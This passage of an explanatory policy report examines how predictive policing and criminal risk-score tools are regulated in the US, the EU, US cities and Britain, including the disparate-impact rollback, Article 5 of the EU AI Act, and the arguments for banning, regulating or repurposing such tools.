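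Disparate-impact claims against police forces and courts depended largely on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. The statute covers only intentional discrimination, but federal agencies had written regulations that also covered unequal effects. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the US Supreme Court ruled that private individuals could not sue under those regulations, leaving only the agencies to enforce them.

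The agencies have begun to give up that power. An executive order of 23 April 2025 told them to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, according to Thompson Coburn's *DOJ Drops Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI*. The Department of Justice (2025) then removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations in a rule that took effect on 10 December 2025. *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* (Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues, 2025) explains that the department will no longer investigate such claims or bring enforcement actions over them. The U.S. Department of Transportation has since issued a matching rule.

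The Justice Department argues that the change follows the statute's original meaning, avoids constitutional problems and cuts compliance costs. Akerman's *The Department of Justice's Final Rule Eliminates Liability for Disparate Impact Discrimination* also says that the change brings the regulations into line with Supreme Court decisions. Another argument for the change is practical: a police force that sends patrols where victims report crime will produce unequal patrol levels if victimisation is unequal, and investigating every such gap would be expensive. But the disparate-impact test already allowed a force to defend a gap by showing a good reason for it.

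The Justice Department matters most here because it funds so much policing, including Chicago's Strategic Subject List. Under the old regulations, it could have investigated whether that list had an unjustified effect on Black residents. It can now act under Title VI only on evidence of intentional discrimination. Opponents can challenge the new rule on procedural grounds because the department issued it without asking for public comment, relying on an exception for matters such as grants and contracts. A later administration could also restore the old regulations. For now, disparate-impact claims depend on other laws, such as an Illinois civil rights statute that lets people sue state and local government over discriminatory effects.

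### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and regulates others according to the risk they pose. Its Article 5(1)(d) deals with predictions about individuals. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* list three conditions, all of which must hold for the ban to apply:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service for this purpose or uses it.
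2. The system assesses or predicts the risk that a person will commit a crime.
3. The assessment rests solely on profiling the person, or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics.

Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their behaviour or economic situation. The characteristics covered include nationality, place of residence, debts and type of car. A system that uses people's age, nationality, address, car and marital status to predict terrorism would therefore be illegal. The Commission thinks the ban probably also covers a police tool that rates children as likely offenders because a sibling or friend has a high score.

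The word "solely" leaves a large gap in the ban, because a police force can avoid the ban by adding other evidence, though the Commission says this evidence must be "real, substantial and meaningful". The ban also doesn't apply when a system supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. This exception would cover an officer who uses software to help assess a witness statement against a suspect, but not a force that scores everyone in a district to find suspects.

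Chicago's list would have been a hard case. Its inputs included recorded events such as arrests and shootings, but using them to estimate whether someone will shoot a stranger next year still looks like profiling. The Commission's guidelines don't bind European courts, so the courts will have to decide how much such records count.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that place-based prediction remains lawful as long as it doesn't profile individuals. The Act also exempts systems used only for national security. According to the Forum, systems that escape the ban will be classed as high-risk and face strict duties. That classification seems too broad for patrol maps, because the European Commission's draft guidance places tools that forecast where crime will happen outside the high-risk category for predicting victims, and includes them in the category for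 predicting offenders only if police mean to use them on specific people. A tool like PredPol's might therefore face neither the ban nor the high-risk duties, although feedback loops are best documented for patrol maps.

Recidivism scores that escape the ban are high-risk, a category in which the European Union (2024) includes systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of someone "offending or re-offending". Their makers will have to manage risks, examine the training data for bias, keep technical records and test accuracy. The data must suit the place where officials use the tool, a requirement that would have raised questions about weights taken from Swedish prisoners. Staff who oversee the system need the training and authority to question its output and to stop using it if it goes wrong. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introduction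 to the Act, notes that public authorities must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The public will see only part of this, because the EU's register of high-risk systems keeps law-enforcement entries in a non-public section.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national regulators were not ready:

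| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Ban in Article 5(1)(d) | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk duties for new recidivism scores | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for public authorities' existing scores | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

An authority that significantly changes the design of an existing tool after 2 December 2027 must comply immediately. This gives authorities a reason not to change old tools, even when refitting them would make them fairer.

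The 2026 amendments also make it easier to look for bias. Checking a score for racial bias usually requires data on race, which EU law protects as sensitive. Previously, only the makers of high-risk systems could use such data for this purpose, but now the authorities that use the systems can too. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they may do so only if strictly necessary, after considering less sensitive or artificial data, and must delete the data promptly. The amendments don't require anyone to carry out these checks.

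Regulators have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025. About a year after the ban first applied, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no regulator had announced any action. It is also unclear how many older tools the Act covers. The Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people, which could exempt a simple points checklist. Dutch officials are still working out whether the Act covers OxRec.

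### Bans in American cities

No US federal law restricts predictive policing as Article 5 does, so cities have acted. In June 2020 Santa Cruz, California, one of PredPol's first customers, became the first American city to ban predictive policing. The city council can still approve a tool that it finds is supported by research and won't perpetuate bias. New Orleans passed a ban in December 2020, and Oakland, the city in Lum and Isaac's simulation, passed one in January 2021.

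Other police departments, including Chicago's, stopped using predictive tools without a ban. Los Angeles ended Operation LASER in 2019 after its police inspector general found inconsistencies in how officers chose and tracked people on the program's list. It dropped PredPol in April 2020, and the police chief cited cost. These departments could legally buy a similar product later.

City bans also apply only to the city's own officers and purchases. They can't stop the Border Patrol from flagging a car on a nearby highway, or a neighbouring police force from pulling it over.

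### Britain's choice

Britain is not bound by the EU's AI Act. In 2025 the Green MP Siân Berry proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would have gone further than the EU's ban. The wording quoted in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ban on predictive policing* would have barred police in England and Wales from predicting crimes "based on profiling of a natural person", or on a person's characteristics, location or past criminal behaviour. The text did not say "solely", so adding other evidence to a profile would not have made the prediction legal. It also covered predictions about groups.

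Eight other MPs backed the amendment. Berry argued that the tools will always depend on flawed data and so will keep identifying over-policed communities as risky. She added that even an accurate tool would threaten privacy and the presumption of innocence. The House of Commons passed the bill in June 2025 without her amendment.

Berry also proposed more openness about police algorithms and a right to ask for human involvement in police decisions. However, Computer Weekly reports that more than 30 civil society groups had warned about the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which has since become law. They said it would let police make fully automated decisions about people as long as they did not use specially protected data such as race, even if they used a proxy such as a postcode.

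A House of Lords inquiry found in 2022 that police forces were "making it up as they go along" when they adopted advanced technology. The UK government has chosen to expand police AI while adding safeguards, and is setting up a national centre called Police.AI to develop and test tools for forces. Alex Murray, who leads on AI for UK police chiefs, has said that some bias will remain in such tools but that police can limit it. It is realistic to aim to limit bias rather than eliminate it, because even a well-designed model inherits some faults from the records it is trained on. But Murray's assurance means little unless forces say how much bias they will accept, how they will measure it and when they would stop using a tool.

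### Ban it, regulate it or use it to help

Amnesty and Statewatch want predictive policing banned. *Comparative Report Calls for Ban on "Predictive Policing" Systems* (Wahl, 2025) summarises a 2025 Statewatch report based on research in Belgium, France, Germany and Spain. Statewatch concluded that the systems lead to racial and economic profiling, and that people can't challenge them because the police use them in secret. Amnesty argues that scoring people before they have done anything undermines the presumption of innocence, and that crime maps subject whole neighbourhoods to mass surveillance.

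The argument from innocence is strongest against person-based lists like the one in Pasco County. Better accuracy wouldn't answer it, because the objection is to how police treat people who haven't committed the predicted crime. The argument is weaker against court scores, at least at sentencing, because the court has already convicted the person and has to choose a punishment. It is also weaker against patrol maps, because police have to patrol somewhere. If the software were banned, commanders would still have the same records and their own hot-spot maps. In the Los Angeles trial, the racial make-up of arrests was much the same whether an analyst or the algorithm drew the map.

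The R Street Institute accepts that predictive policing raises legitimate concerns about bias, transparency and civil liberties, but argues that it can help police use scarce resources well if they use it carefully, confirm that it works and add the right safeguards. British police chiefs make a similar argument based on efficiency.

Unlike a ban, regulation lets agencies keep tools that work and discard those that don't. But it depends on checks that police forces often skip, as Chicago's did with the later versions of its list. The case for regulation would be stronger if forces had to publish independent tests before using a tool, and if the tool were suspended automatically when a new test was overdue. The US Bureau of Prisons has kept using PATTERN even though its required reviews are late.

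*Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas et al., 2018) argues that the central question about risk scores is their purpose, more than their accuracy or bias. Punishment can itself cause reoffending, for instance if someone loses a job because of a jail term. A model trained on the outcome learns to treat people who have been to jail as dangerous, and jailing them again can make the prediction come true. The paper proposes using machine learning to look for possible causes of crime, then causal methods to test which kinds of help reduce it. For example, this approach would test whether finding an unemployed person a job lowers their risk, rather than counting unemployment as a reason to hold them, as a risk score might.

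Using predictions to direct help also makes mistakes less harmful. A court that offers a free ride to someone who would have appeared anyway loses only the fare, so it can set a much lower threshold for acting than a court that jails people.

Whether people with risk scores get real help depends on who provides it. In Chicago, the police offer of social services came with the risk of harsher charges later. In the European Commission's example of a tool that rates children, police monitor the children and refer them to youth care services. A supportive system would probably have to keep its scores away from police and prosecutors and let people refuse help without penalty.

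The services also have to exist. In *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice* (Hendrix, 2026), an interview about his new book, *Algorithmic Realism*, Ben Green describes working on a model to help Memphis decide which run-down properties needed investment. The city did not have the money to act on the predictions, and the software soon stopped working because nobody had the resources to maintain it. Green, whose experiments tested how people use risk scores, argues that data scientists should judge an algorithm by what it does in the world rather than by accuracy scores or fairness measures. By that standard, a county that can't pay for drug treatment gains little from predicting who needs it.

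### Do audits and bans change outcomes?

Official reviews led to OxRec's suspension and a rebuilt version of PATTERN, and the inspector general's review in Los Angeles helped end Operation LASER. But Chicago kept using its list after RAND's unfavourable evaluation.

None of this shows whether fewer people were wrongly jailed or patrols became fairer. That would require comparing arrests or detentions before and after an audit or ban with those in similar places without one. No such study seems to have been published for audits or bans of these tools.

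Santa Cruz is not a clear test of what bans do, because its police chief had already stopped using predictive policing in 2017, three years before the ban. Bans on patrol software may also have little immediate effect where officers ignored the forecasts, as they did in Plainfield. Bans could matter more in places like Pasco County, where deputies went to the homes of people on a list.

The warnings that Wisconsin requires with risk scores would be easier to test. A court could attach them to the reports in randomly chosen cases, give judges the scores without warnings in the others, and compare the sentences. The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, showed that courts can run this kind of experiment. Wisconsin courts would need the state supreme court's permission to leave the warnings out, but a state that doesn't yet require them could start right away.
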